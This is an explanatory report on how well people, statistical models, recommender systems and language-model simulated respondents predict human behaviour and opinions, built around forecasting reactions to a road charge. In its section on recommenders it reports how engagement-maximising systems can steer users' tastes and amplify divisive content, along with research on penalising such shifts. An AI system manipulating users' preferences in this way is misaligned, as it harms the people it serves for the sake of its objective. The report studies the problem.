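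Reviewers also have to guess how much people will mind a measure once they are living with it. Research on affective forecasting, the prediction of one's own future feelings, has found large errors about events as varied as a break-up, a decision on academic tenure and the defeat of a favourite team. People tend to overestimate how much an event will affect their emotions, which Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and their colleagues named the impact bias. One cause is that people imagining an event focus on it and overlook the rest of their lives. A driver imagining a road charge may think of the bill and forget that most of the week will be much as before. This is one possible explanation for the rise in support for Stockholm's charge once the trial was under way.

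Experience does not reliably correct people's forecasts of their own feelings, because they misremember how they felt. Holidaymakers who had overestimated how much they would enjoy a bicycle trip later reported enjoying it as much as they had expected.

### Voters against their own records

In the United States, official records show whether a registered voter turned out, so researchers can compare a voter's stated intention and past behaviour with what they did next. Rogers and Aida did this in *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased* (2013), using seven surveys from three elections, with 29,403 interviews in all.

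In the 2008 presidential election, 13% of people who had said they were almost certain to vote did not, while more than half of those who had said they would not vote did. The researchers then fitted statistical models to see how much of the variation in turnout they could explain from people's answers, their past votes, or both. Every model also included age and gender.

| Information in the model | 2008 presidential election | New Jersey, 2009 | Wisconsin recall, 2011 |
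|---|---|---|---|
| Stated intention | 4.0% | 3.5% | 13.6% |
| Past votes | 10.8% | 5.5% | 18.1% |
| Both | 12.3% | 6.9% | 22.1% |

The past was more informative than the intention in all three elections, though none of the models explained most of the variation.

The New Jersey survey shows that a voting record can be a better predictor of turnout than a sincere intention to vote. In the five days before the election, callers asked Black and Hispanic voters who had turned out in 2008 but not in 2006 whether they planned to vote. Of those who said yes, 5,874 had voted in neither of the two earlier New Jersey elections that Rogers and Aida used as a record of past voting. Only 39.8% of these people voted, so predicting from their record that they would not vote would have been right about 60% of the time.

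The same calculation can include everyone who answered yes or no and whose past votes the researchers tabulated, which makes 11,054 people:

| Rule for guessing who votes | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Believe each person's answer | 53% |
| Assume that nobody votes | 58% |
| Assume that people vote if they did so in at least one of the two earlier elections | 64% |

People's answers still helped predict whether they would vote. Among those with no earlier votes, 40% of the people who said yes went on to vote, compared with 24% of those who said no. A good forecaster would give those who said yes a higher probability of voting, but would still predict that any given person in either group would not vote.

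This example favours the voting record, because the survey deliberately sampled irregular voters. In the presidential election, believing everyone who gave a firm answer would have been right about 87% of the time, as would assuming that everyone votes. In Wisconsin, believing people's answers would have been right about 81% of the time, as would going by their past votes. The record still explained more of the variation in turnout in those elections, because the models estimate probabilities and past votes help show that one likely voter is much more likely to turn out than another.

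Intentions predicted behaviour well when they agreed with habit. Of the people who had voted in both previous general elections and were almost certain that they would vote in 2008, 93% did. Of those with the same record who said they would stay at home, only 24% did. Forgetfulness does not explain this, since 80% of respondents in Wisconsin correctly recalled whether they had voted in an election a few months earlier. Rogers and Aida asked half the respondents to recall that vote before making their prediction and the other half afterwards, and 80% of each group predicted correctly. As with the students and their assignment, people had the relevant facts in mind but made little use of them.

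### What outsiders know and what only the person knows

An outsider who has records of many similar people, or of this person's own past behaviour, can start from what usually happens. An outsider also has no wish to make her look good, but the evidence that this makes outsiders more accurate is mixed. Buehler and colleagues told some students that a study was meant to check the accuracy of their predictions, which should have discouraged boasting, but these students were just as optimistic as the rest. Vanity also wouldn't explain why people say they won't vote and then do, although some of them may have said no to end the phone call.

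Some voters do seem to have misled their callers. In *Unacquainted Callers Can Predict Which Citizens Will Vote*, Rogers reports a study of 4,463 people who all told campaign callers they would vote. Those whom callers rated as certain to vote were twice as likely to do so as those rated as unlikely. A second study found that the callers were picking up nonverbal signals of uncertainty and deception. These voters may have had a better forecast than the one they gave, and a planner given only the survey form would miss it.

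Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, proposes that people judge themselves more accurately than others do on traits that are hard to observe, such as neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood), but less accurately on traits that people strongly want or don't want to have, such as intelligence. In her account for the Association for Psychological Science, close friends and relatives often gave more flattering ratings than people gave themselves, so simple vanity doesn't explain the difference. Friends and relatives still rated the cleverest people highest, while people's own ratings bore almost no relation to their actual intelligence, because some overestimated themselves and others underestimated themselves.

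Outsiders also seem to predict a person's visible behaviour better than the person does. W. W. Norton's *Accurate Self-Knowledge* cites a 1996 study in which acquaintances' judgements of traits such as talkativeness and assertiveness predicted behaviour better than people's own judgements in nearly every comparison. If this carries over to road charges, a resident can judge whether she resents a charge better than she can predict whether it will make her stop driving.

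People also know things about themselves that no record contains yet. A woman who has driven into the centre every weekday for ten years looks certain to pay the charge, but she may have just accepted a job in another town. This may be one reason why Rogers and Aida's models did best in every election when they combined past votes with stated intentions. A planner that predicts drivers' behaviour should therefore ask them what they intend to do, then adjust their answers using their past behaviour and the accuracy of similar people's answers.

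### Contests between a person and a model

To show that an AI system can predict people's behaviour better than they can, a study has to have the people and the system forecast the same later behaviour, and the system's forecasts have to be more accurate. Inferring people's tastes or personality from what they have clicked on doesn't show this, because the people have made no forecasts to compare with the system's.

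Rogers and Aida's comparison is relevant here, although it used a simple regression instead of an AI system. The regression predicted turnout better than the voters themselves did. The researchers fitted their models to the same voters on whom they scored them, so the figures measure how well each model fits past data, not the accuracy of forecasts made before the election. This probably makes little difference with thousands of voters and so few variables. A bigger limitation is that turnout suits a statistical model unusually well, since voters face nearly the same choice every few years and officials record whether they vote.

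When a city introduces its first road charge, the councillor has never faced the choice she is trying to imagine, and the planner has no record of her or anyone else in the city facing it. The planner would have to work from charges in other cities, or from how local drivers responded when fuel or parking became more expensive, and these cases may not be similar enough.

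## What recommender systems know about their users

Online shops, video platforms and social networks log the choices that the same people make among similar items every day, whereas a planner has no comparable records before a city's first road charge. Recommender systems use these logs to predict what a person will like. Researchers have compared some of these predictions with ones made by friends and spouses, which tests whether software can predict individuals and not just totals.

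### Filling in a table of ratings

Many recommender systems rely on collaborative filtering. *Eigentaste*, a paper on recommending jokes, describes this as using a group of users' known preferences to predict a new user's unknown preferences. In a common version, the system learns a few numbers for each user and each item and multiplies them to predict a rating.

The table gives four people's ratings of four jokes, on a scale from 0 to 10. The pairs in brackets are the numbers the system has learned. Dan has not yet read joke 4.

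| | Joke 1 (3, 1) | Joke 2 (1, 3) | Joke 3 (2, 2) | Joke 4 (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (2, 1) | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Ben (1, 2) | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Cleo (3, 1) | 10 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Dan (2, 0) | 6 | 2 | 4 | ? |

To predict a rating, the system multiplies the person's first number by the joke's first number, does the same with the second numbers, and adds the two products. For Ana and joke 1 this gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7.

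The system starts with random numbers, predicts every rating that it already has, and measures the errors. It then adjusts all the numbers slightly to make the errors smaller, and repeats this until they stop shrinking. If r is a known rating, and p and q are the numbers for the person and the joke, it is looking for the values that minimise

Σ (r − p₁q₁ − p₂q₂)²

where the sum runs over all known ratings. Designers usually add a penalty for large numbers, so that a handful of odd ratings cannot distort the result.

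For Dan and joke 4, the prediction is 2 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2. This is much lower than both Dan's average rating of 4 and the average of 4.7 that the others gave the joke, because joke 4 resembles joke 2, which Dan disliked. Nobody specified what makes the two jokes similar, and the system's numbers need not correspond to anything with a name, such as wordplay. Real ratings never fit this neatly, and real systems use more numbers per person.

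### Friends, spouses and jokes

In *Making sense of recommendations*, Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019) compared how well recommender systems and people predict which jokes somebody would find funny. They chose jokes because people should have many advantages at this task, but the recommender systems still did better than strangers, friends and family.

Cass Sunstein described one of the experiments in a column for Valley News (2016), before the paper appeared. The researchers recruited 61 pairs of visitors at a Chicago museum, mostly friends or relatives. Each person rated the same 12 jokes, then saw four of their partner's ratings and predicted the other eight. The system also worked from four ratings, but it had learned from 454 people how ratings of different jokes correlate. People predicted fairly well, and the system did considerably better.

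*It's No Joke* (2020) quotes a later Forbes article that describes a different sample, with 33 jokes and 75 pairs, 71% of whom had known each other for more than five years. The algorithm picked the jokes that people found funniest 61% of the time and the human judges did so 57% of the time, a small foresight gap of four percentage points. Part of the gap probably came from the system having better information about the jokes, not the person. Hundreds of ratings show which jokes people usually don't find funny, while a wife who knows her husband's humour well has to guess this from her own reaction.

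Greene and Shmueli (2019), in *How Personal Is Machine Learning Personalization?*, object that the researchers had already done the hardest part by choosing the 12 jokes. The researchers had picked jokes suited to the participants' language, country and location from a nearly endless supply, and the algorithm only had to rank those 12. Greene and Shmueli raise the same objection about online shops, whose visitors have already shown an interest in the goods by coming to the site.

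The objection leaves the comparison with friends intact, since they judged the same short list, but it limits what the result implies about planners. Ranking a dozen road charges that officials have drafted resembles the joke experiment, but an AI planner also has to come up with the drafts, which the experiment did not test.

People were reluctant to rely on the recommender systems even though the systems were more accurate than people. Yeomans and colleagues attribute this partly to a belief that human recommendations are easier to understand, and conclude that an accurate system must also be understood. A council might similarly prefer a colleague's hunch to a better forecast that it cannot understand.

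That preference is sometimes justified. *Recommendation as Generalization* cites a 2008 study in which strangers outperformed automated recommendations for users with atypical profiles. Collaborative filtering depends on finding people with similar tastes, and few people share an unusual user's tastes. An AI planner may therefore be worst at predicting the reactions of residents whom its plan affects in unusual ways, such as a night-shift nurse who has to drive.

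### Personality from Facebook likes

Estimating personality is further from a recommender's normal work, but the method is similar. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) used data from 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. A model estimated their answers from the pages and posts they had liked on Facebook. According to *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being*, the model was a LASSO regression, which gives each like a weight, sets many weights to zero, and adds up the rest to estimate a trait such as extraversion. Youyou and colleagues cross-validated the model by fitting it to some volunteers and testing it on others.

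An earlier study by Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel was even closer to collaborative filtering. According to *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, they compressed a table of 55,000 likes into 100 components and used those to predict users' characteristics.

In the 2015 study, the model's estimates correlated at 0.56 with the volunteers' own questionnaire scores, and their Facebook friends' judgements correlated at 0.49, according to the abstract that Bownds (2015) reproduces. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 31% for the model and 24% for the friends. *Toward Psychoinformatics* makes the same calculation for the earlier study, where a typical correlation of 0.40 meant that only 16% of the variation overlapped. The 2015 model was more accurate than friends, but it left most of the variation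 in people's scores unexplained.

The model did better with more likes. The Stanford Daily's *Researchers find computers are better predictors of personality than friends, family* reports that it needed 10 likes to beat a colleague, 70 to beat a friend or roommate, 150 to beat a family member and 300 to beat a spouse. The average user had 277. However, the human judges filled in a questionnaire of only 10 items, which is a cruder measure than a longer one and may account for some of the model's lead.

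All these comparisons treat the volunteers' own answers as correct, so no other judgement could have been more accurate. The researchers also looked at outcomes outside the questionnaire, such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The model's personality scores predicted these better than the friends' judgements did, and for some outcomes better than the volunteers' own personality scores.

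Nobody had asked the volunteers to predict those outcomes, so this doesn't show that Facebook likes reveal more about people than people know about themselves. A smoker knows that he smokes, even if his conscientiousness score doesn't predict it. Likes can also contain direct evidence about an outcome that a general personality questionnaire leaves out, such as a like on a political party's page.

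### What people click on and what they want

Commercial platforms mostly predict actions. Greene and Shmueli describe how Instagram chose posts for its Explore page in 2019. The system found accounts similar to those a user had visited, sampled 500 items from them, and narrowed these down in stages to 25. For each of the 25, it predicted the probability of actions such as "like", "save" or "see fewer posts like this", then ranked the items by a weighted sum of these probabilities. Instagram's engineers set the weights, so the ranking reflected their assumptions about what users want.

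*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, challenges platforms' common assumption that people want whatever they choose. In its model, a user has two sets of preferences. One is impulsive and depends on what is in front of her, while the other reflects whether she thinks staying is worth her time. The platform tries to make her as well off as possible, but it can only observe how long she stays.

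A simplified version with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose the first video of an evening is worth 3 points to a user, and each further one subtracts 1 point because she would rather be asleep. After every video, she impulsively watches another with probability p. Otherwise she stops to think and leaves. On average she watches p/(1 − p) further videos, so the visit is worth 3 − p/(1 − p) points.

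| Strength of impulse (p) | Videos per visit | Value of the visit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | −1.0 |

When the platform finds videos that raise p from 0.5 to 0.7, it sees longer visits and concludes that she likes the videos, although each visit is now worth about a third as much to her. At 0.8, a visit leaves her worse off than staying away. If she realises this, she deletes the app, and viewing drops from its highest level to nothing. The full model also produces long visits of little value and users who suddenly quit. Better videos lengthen visits in the model too, so the platform can't tell from visit length alone whether it has improved the videos or raised p.

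Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested the difference on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). For each of several hundred users, they collected tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm had selected and the latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see it. The algorithm's selection contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents. Users did not prefer the political tweets it picked, and these tweets left them with a worse view of the other side.

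The researchers also ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, which reduced angry and hostile content but may have reinforced echo chambers. People may say they want less anger because it sounds better, and they often misjudge their own behaviour and feelings, so neither their answers nor their clicks are conclusive evidence of what they want. Similarly, a planner could forecast perfectly how many drivers will pay a road charge without being able to predict whether they will think it was worth the money.

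### Systems that change the tastes they predict

A platform's predictions also determine what users see next, which makes recommendation a case of performative prediction. This can change users' preferences as well as their next click. For example, a user who sees mostly football because the system predicts that she likes it may come to like it more.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and three colleagues point out that anyone who chooses a recommender also chooses, in effect, how its users' preferences will change. The danger depends partly on the period over which the system maximises engagement. A system that maximises clicks over a year may gain a lot by showing a user something dull today to change her taste by next month, because a user whose interests have narrowed to a few reliable topics is easier to satisfy. It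 would gain nothing from this if it maximised only today's clicks. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training favours whichever sequence of recommendations produces the most clicks.

Carroll and his colleagues propose estimating such shifts before a system goes into use. They train a model of users on past interactions and use it to simulate how preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then penalise the recommender if those preferences depart from a standard for acceptable change, such as how they would have developed without interference. In tests on simulated users, this avoided manipulative behaviour while still producing engagement. The results depend on how well the simulation captures the way tastes change, and people can reasonably disagree about which changes are acceptable.

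Field experiments can measure how recommendations influence real users. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports one on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but does not show them. For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and went down the list in groups of three. Within each group, they randomly assigned one film to be available for recommendation, one to appear only in surveys, and one to a control group, so the three sets were about equally appealing to that user. The surveys showed users a film's title and poster and asked how they expected to rate it, which brought the film to their attention without recommending it.

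The main analysis covered 1,006 people over about six months. In the researchers' preferred estimate, users watched 1.2% of the control films, 1.4% of those that appeared only in their surveys, and about 3% of the recommended ones. By that estimate, more than half of the viewings of recommended films would not have happened in those months if the films had only appeared in a survey. The researchers' other estimates imply a share between about 36% and 50%. Users may not have watched more films overall, because a recommended film could have replaced another one.

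Recommendations raised the chance that a user would open a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 1.2%. On average, they did not change how sure users were of their expected rating or bring that rating closer to the site's prediction. Among users who had been very unsure about a film, recommendations slightly changed how sure they were and moved their expected rating slightly closer to the prediction. If people are also easiest to influence when they know little about a policy, an official forecast could affect opinion most before a road charge starts, when nobody in the city has tried one.

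The users were better at self-prediction than many of the people in psychologists' experiments. For films they went on to watch, the ratings they expected to give matched on average the ratings they later gave, and their errors were larger where they had said they were less certain. However, the study admitted only experienced users, who had rated more than 100 films.

When viewings depend this much on recommendations, a platform's logs are a poor record of what its users would choose unaided. Recommenders are usually tested by hiding some of the recorded choices and checking whether the system can predict them. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) criticises this test for missing much of the feedback between system and user, because earlier recommendations have already influenced the hidden choices. The MovieLens researchers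 could separate prediction from influence only because they withheld some good recommendations at random. A little randomness may also benefit users. In a theoretical model described by Dolan (2026) in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, very accurate recommendations make entertainment dull over time, while occasional random ones help people discover new tastes.

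### Counting words against language models

Language models can predict reactions to items that nobody has rated, because they can read the item and a description of the person. Bojic, Felfernig and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Agents Predict Social Media Reactions but Do Not Outperform Text Classifiers* with 1,511 people in Serbia who had each answered a survey and reacted to 56 social media posts. They turned each person's survey answers into a written profile and prompted 27 language models to react to the same posts as that person would. The models chose among five possible reactions, including no reaction, and were right 70.7% of the time. The best model was 13 percentage points more accurate than the worst.

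A high percentage can be misleading if one reaction is much more common than the others, because a model could score well by always guessing that reaction. In a second study, the researchers therefore asked only whether the person would like or dislike a post, and scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guesses that carry no information. The language models scored 0.29.

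A much simpler program scored 0.36. It counted the words in the profile and the post, gave more weight to rare words (TF-IDF), and combined the counts in a logistic regression. Bojic adds in *Can you out-predict the AI?* that the best language model, GPT-5.2, beat programs that saw only demographic data. He concludes that the useful information was in the words and that simulating a person added nothing to it.

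That conclusion may go slightly too far, because the researchers had trained the simple program on examples of people's reactions, while the language models had no training for the task. The result shows that some relevant data can make up for a far less capable model, which matters to anyone who wants to check an AI planner's forecasts with simple tools. It does not show that language models would still do worse if they had the same examples, and the wide spread in scores among the 27 suggests that newer ones could do better. The scores also cannot show whether there is a foresight gap, because they do not include human predictions of the same reactions.

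Bojic reports that the language models were 67.9% accurate on positively framed posts and 54.8% accurate on negative ones. This matters because a cautious planner most needs to foresee negative reactions. People may have a similar weakness. *Preference Prediction in Couples* cites research suggesting that other people's likes are easier to predict than their dislikes, because dislikes are often more ambiguous. Negative posts, dislikes and opposition to a policy are different things, but a planner that predicts approval better than anger would tend to overestimate how popular its own proposals are.

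### Familiar choices and new plans

Nearly all of this evidence concerns choices that people make often, among familiar kinds of items, with results that arrive quickly. A recommender that misjudges someone can soon correct itself, but most plans offer no such opportunity. In the table of jokes, a city's first road charge would be a column with no ratings, and collaborative filtering cannot predict ratings for an empty column. A program that reads descriptions can still make a prediction, as the word counter did for new posts, but only to the extent that the new item resembles old ones in ways the description captures.

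A platform can also tolerate far more mistakes than a council deciding on a road charge. MovieLens displayed eight top recommendations at a time, and although users watched only about 3% of the films in the recommended set, the site was useful if they enjoyed one of them. A council approves only one charge, and a system that is excellent at picking eight promising options may be bad at predicting whether a particular one will work.

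Such methods can be useful even when the stakes are high. Sunstein's column in Valley News also describes preliminary research on bail, led by Kleinberg, which suggested that an algorithm could help judges cut crime by released defendants by 20% without releasing fewer people. Courts make bail decisions constantly and can record what released defendants do next. A road charge becomes somewhat more like this once it is running, since the city can change the price or the hours and observe drivers' responses within weeks. The council has the least data for the forecast it needs before its first vote.

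## Language models that answer surveys in people's place

A council with no records of how its residents respond to road charges can survey them, but surveys cost money and take weeks. A planner might instead describe each resident to a language model and have the model fill in the questionnaire. A simulated respondent is a language model prompted or trained to answer as a person, or a type of person, would. A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from data about one real person. If simulated answers were accurate, a planner could use them to compare its drafts before the council saw any.

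### From a one-line profile to a two-hour interview

The simplest method is to give the model a demographic profile, followed by a survey question with numbered answers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) gives the example "You are a 45-year-old White man ... a strong Republican". The researcher either takes the answer the model writes or reads off the probability it assigns to each number. Repeating this for a few thousand profiles that match the population produces a simulated poll.

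Lisa Argyle and five colleagues made the method popular in 2023. They reported that GPT-3, a far weaker model than current ones, could reproduce the spread of survey answers within demographic groups, and they called its output "silicon samples" (recounted in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026). Ahn and colleagues rescored GPT-3's predictions on four questions from a 2016 election survey and found that predicting the average human answer for everybody would have come closer to what individual participants said.

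Later researchers gave the models more information about each person, such as answers to other surveys or an interview transcript. Some also fine-tuned the models, adjusting their parameters on some people's answers before using them to predict other people's.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) compared these methods on the same 1,052 American adults. They collected the data in the summer of 2024 and first ran the simulations on GPT-4o. The current version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5.

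Each participant spoke for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which followed a script of 99 questions about their life and views and added about 80 follow-up questions of its own. Participants then answered a personality questionnaire and the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

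To simulate a participant, the researchers put that person's data into a prompt, added up to four survey questions and instructed the model to imitate the person. They withheld the person's own answers to those questions. They also checked all 54,694 pairings of survey and interview questions for near-duplicates and dropped 27 survey questions as a result, leaving 150.

| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
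|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's commonest answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with fine-tuning on other participants | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

A demographic prompt was barely more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. The interview and survey answers together added over 12 percentage points. The interview helped partly because the transcripts contained the answer to about one question in ten. They gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Deleting a random 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

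Decision trees that used demographics and other survey answers did about as well as the language model, and were right 72.6% of the time. But they had to learn from other participants' answers to the same question, which the prompted model didn't have. A planner with a new question wouldn't have those answers either, so the language model's result is more useful than their similar accuracy suggests.

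The economic games were the only part of the comparison with money at stake for participants. In the dictator game, for example, one player decides how much of a sum to give to another. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations had an average error of 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Guessing the sample's average for everyone gave an error of 0.28. When participants played again, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.24, but the fine-tuned model predicted the same answer for nearly everyone.

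The prompted simulations' choices were closer than people's to the ones that earn the most money, a distortion known as hyper-rationality. Richer data did not reduce it. This matters for a road charge because people facing one also weigh money against other things, although sharing a few dollars with a stranger is very different from commuting.

Five of the eleven authors have a stake in companies that simulate people. They state that the study's design, data collection and first analyses predate both companies, but the revision does not.

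### Why 85% sounds better than it is

The most widely quoted result of this project is that simulations were 85% as accurate as the participants themselves. It comes from the 2024 version. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, explain that it is a normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = accuracy / retest consistency

It seems unfair to expect a model to get every answer right if people change a fifth of their own answers within two weeks. The ratio allows for this, but it also gives credit for answers that anyone could guess. The table shows the ratio for the current results, along with how much of the gap between always giving the most common answer (59.3%) and retest consistency (79.5%) each method closes.

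| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same, fine-tuned | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |

A normalised accuracy of 75% therefore requires no knowledge of the individual, and random guessing would score 44%. The best prompted simulation covers two thirds of the distance from 75% to 100%, which is a substantial result, but "92% as accurate as the person" makes it sound almost complete.

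A model's accuracy can also exceed a person's retest consistency. Suppose a resident is undecided about a road charge and answers "yes" four times out of five, at random. The probability that two of her answers agree is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A model that always predicts "yes" for her is right 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.80 / 0.68, or about 118%. It still doesn't predict her answers better than she can, because she would also predict "yes" if asked which answer she was more likely to give.

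The participants in Park and colleagues' study answered the same questions twice and were not asked to forecast anything, so matching or even exceeding their consistency on the retest is different from predicting their answers better than they could themselves.

### Two thousand twins and 164 new questions

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) describes a harder test, run by researchers mostly at Columbia University. They started with about 2,000 Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions, mainly about personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's full record and invited the same people to 19 new studies. In total, 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share an article or apply for a job.

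To score a twin on each outcome, the researchers took the distance between its answer and the person's, divided it by the range of the scale, and subtracted the result from 1. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the score is 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83. This measure is lenient because a wrong answer still scores high if it is close. The researchers also computed the correlation between twins' and people's answers for each outcome, which shows whether people who gave higher answers tended to have twins that gave higher answers.

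| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Giving the twins the full record instead of only demographics improved the correlation but did not make them more accurate by a statistically significant amount. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people of similar background who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Twins that know only the demographics might both answer 3, while twins with the full record might answer 3 and 5. Each answer is still one point off, but the second pair is in the right order. Even so, a correlation of 0.2 means the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation among people.

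The twins' answers also varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average they were closer to the answers of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. The twins expressed more trust in other people, more support for government regulation of fees and more willingness to pay taxes for better healthcare than their human counterparts did. Twins with the same leanings could make a road charge look more popular than it is.

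### Why the two studies disagree

Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations in their personality test, where even demographic simulations reached 0.73. A large part of the difference comes from how the correlations were calculated. For personality, Park and colleagues correlated each person's scores with the simulation's across traits, whereas Peng and colleagues correlated answers across people for one outcome at a time. In an invented example, three residents rate three statements from 1 to 7, and a model predicts that everyone will give each statement its average rating.

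| Statement | Resident A | Resident B | Resident C | Prediction for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic is a problem | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Buses should run more often | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| I would pay to drive into the centre | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

In each column, the prediction correlates with that resident's answers at 0.97 or more, because everyone likes buses better than charges. In each row, the prediction is the same for every resident, so it can't show who is more willing to pay. A model can score well down the columns just by knowing how people generally answer each question, so only the comparison along the rows tests whether it knows how the residents differ.

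The tasks differed too. Park and colleagues mostly predicted attitudes from other attitudes in the same survey and from interviews about people's lives and opinions. Peng and colleagues used personality and cognitive tests to predict reactions to new material on unrelated subjects. It is easier to predict a person's view of abortion from her view of religion than to predict from her test scores whether she will share an article.

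Opus 5.5 is also newer than GPT-4.1, but a newer model alone may not help much. Peng and colleagues tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and no version of the twins had a correlation above 0.232. Park and colleagues later repeated some of the Columbia tests on their own participants. Simulations given only demographics agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the actual person 61%. Simulations given the interview and survey answers agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with the person 73%. Relevant data can therefore make a twin more like its person than like the underlying model.

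People's answers might also be too random for any twin to predict. Ahn and colleagues examined this using the Columbia group's original survey, in which participants answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. They divided each answer into parts. Suppose residents rate a road charge at 40 out of 100 on average and one woman rates it at 75. Of the 35-point difference, 5 points might come from her habit of rating everything highly, 10 from her mood that day, and 20 from a lasting opinion about road charges.

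In the real data, 61% of the variation around the average persisted from one occasion to the next, and most of that was specific to particular questions. The twins' predictions accounted for about 5% of the variation, so most of what they missed was stable and in principle predictable. They captured about a tenth of people's lasting opinions on particular questions, while a person's earlier answer to the same question captured 58%. A planner would therefore learn more about a resident's view of a charge by asking her once than by reading her answers to 500 questions about other things.

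### Consistent answers and valid answers

Psychologists distinguish the reliability of a test, which is how consistent its results are, from its validity, which is whether it measures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always shows five kilos too much is reliable but not valid. Several audits published in 2026 applied this distinction to simulated respondents.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 language models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about change at work, their engagement and their performance. The models got the direction of most relationships right. But their answers were too consistent with one another, so the usual statistics make a questionnaire look more reliable than it is.

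A regression fitted to the simulated data nevertheless predicted real employees' answers worse than assuming that everyone was average, while one fitted to human data did better than that assumption. On an overall measure of similarity to the human data, the best language model scored 0.81. A statistical model that reproduced the averages and correlations in other employees' answers scored 0.82, and the real answers of the same people scored 0.89.

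Bang and colleagues found a similar problem in simulations of three American political surveys. Most people form opinions issue by issue, so someone's view on climate policy only weakly predicts their view on veterans' healthcare. In simulations based on demographics, answers on unrelated subjects were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as among real people, and party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced model they tested, showed these effects most strongly.

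Researchers often try to make a simulated public more varied by telling the model that people hold mixed views, or by raising its temperature, a setting that makes its choices more random. The answers then look more varied, but each simulated person becomes less consistent when asked the same question again. With one model, these methods cut retest reliability to between 33% and 59% of the human level. Polling this public twice would show about twice as much change of opinion as polling real people twice.

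Bang and colleagues' solution gives each simulated person a random but fixed set of deviations from the party line. For example, one simulated Republican might be more liberal than other Republicans on taxes and average on everything else. This raised reliability to 95% of the human level on one survey and brought the correlations between issues closer to human ones. Because the deviations are random, a simulated respondent can be about as consistent as a human without being a valid guide to what any particular person thinks.

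Predictions can become more varied without becoming more accurate about individuals. Ahn and colleagues found that fine-tuning the Columbia twins on participants' earlier answers raised the spread of the twins' predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but made them worse at capturing individuals' opinions on specific questions. Fine-tuning did improve predictions of individuals in Park and colleagues' study, but their model had been trained on other people's answers to the same questions.

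### Simulated polls of American opinion

Errors about individuals might still cancel out in a poll's totals, as they did in Stockholm's traffic forecasts. Pew Research Center, which regularly polls Americans, tested whether they do. According to its *Methodology* (2026), researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to build a twin for each of several thousand members of its survey panel. They then gave the twins three surveys from early 2026, repeating two of the surveys within days of the originals.

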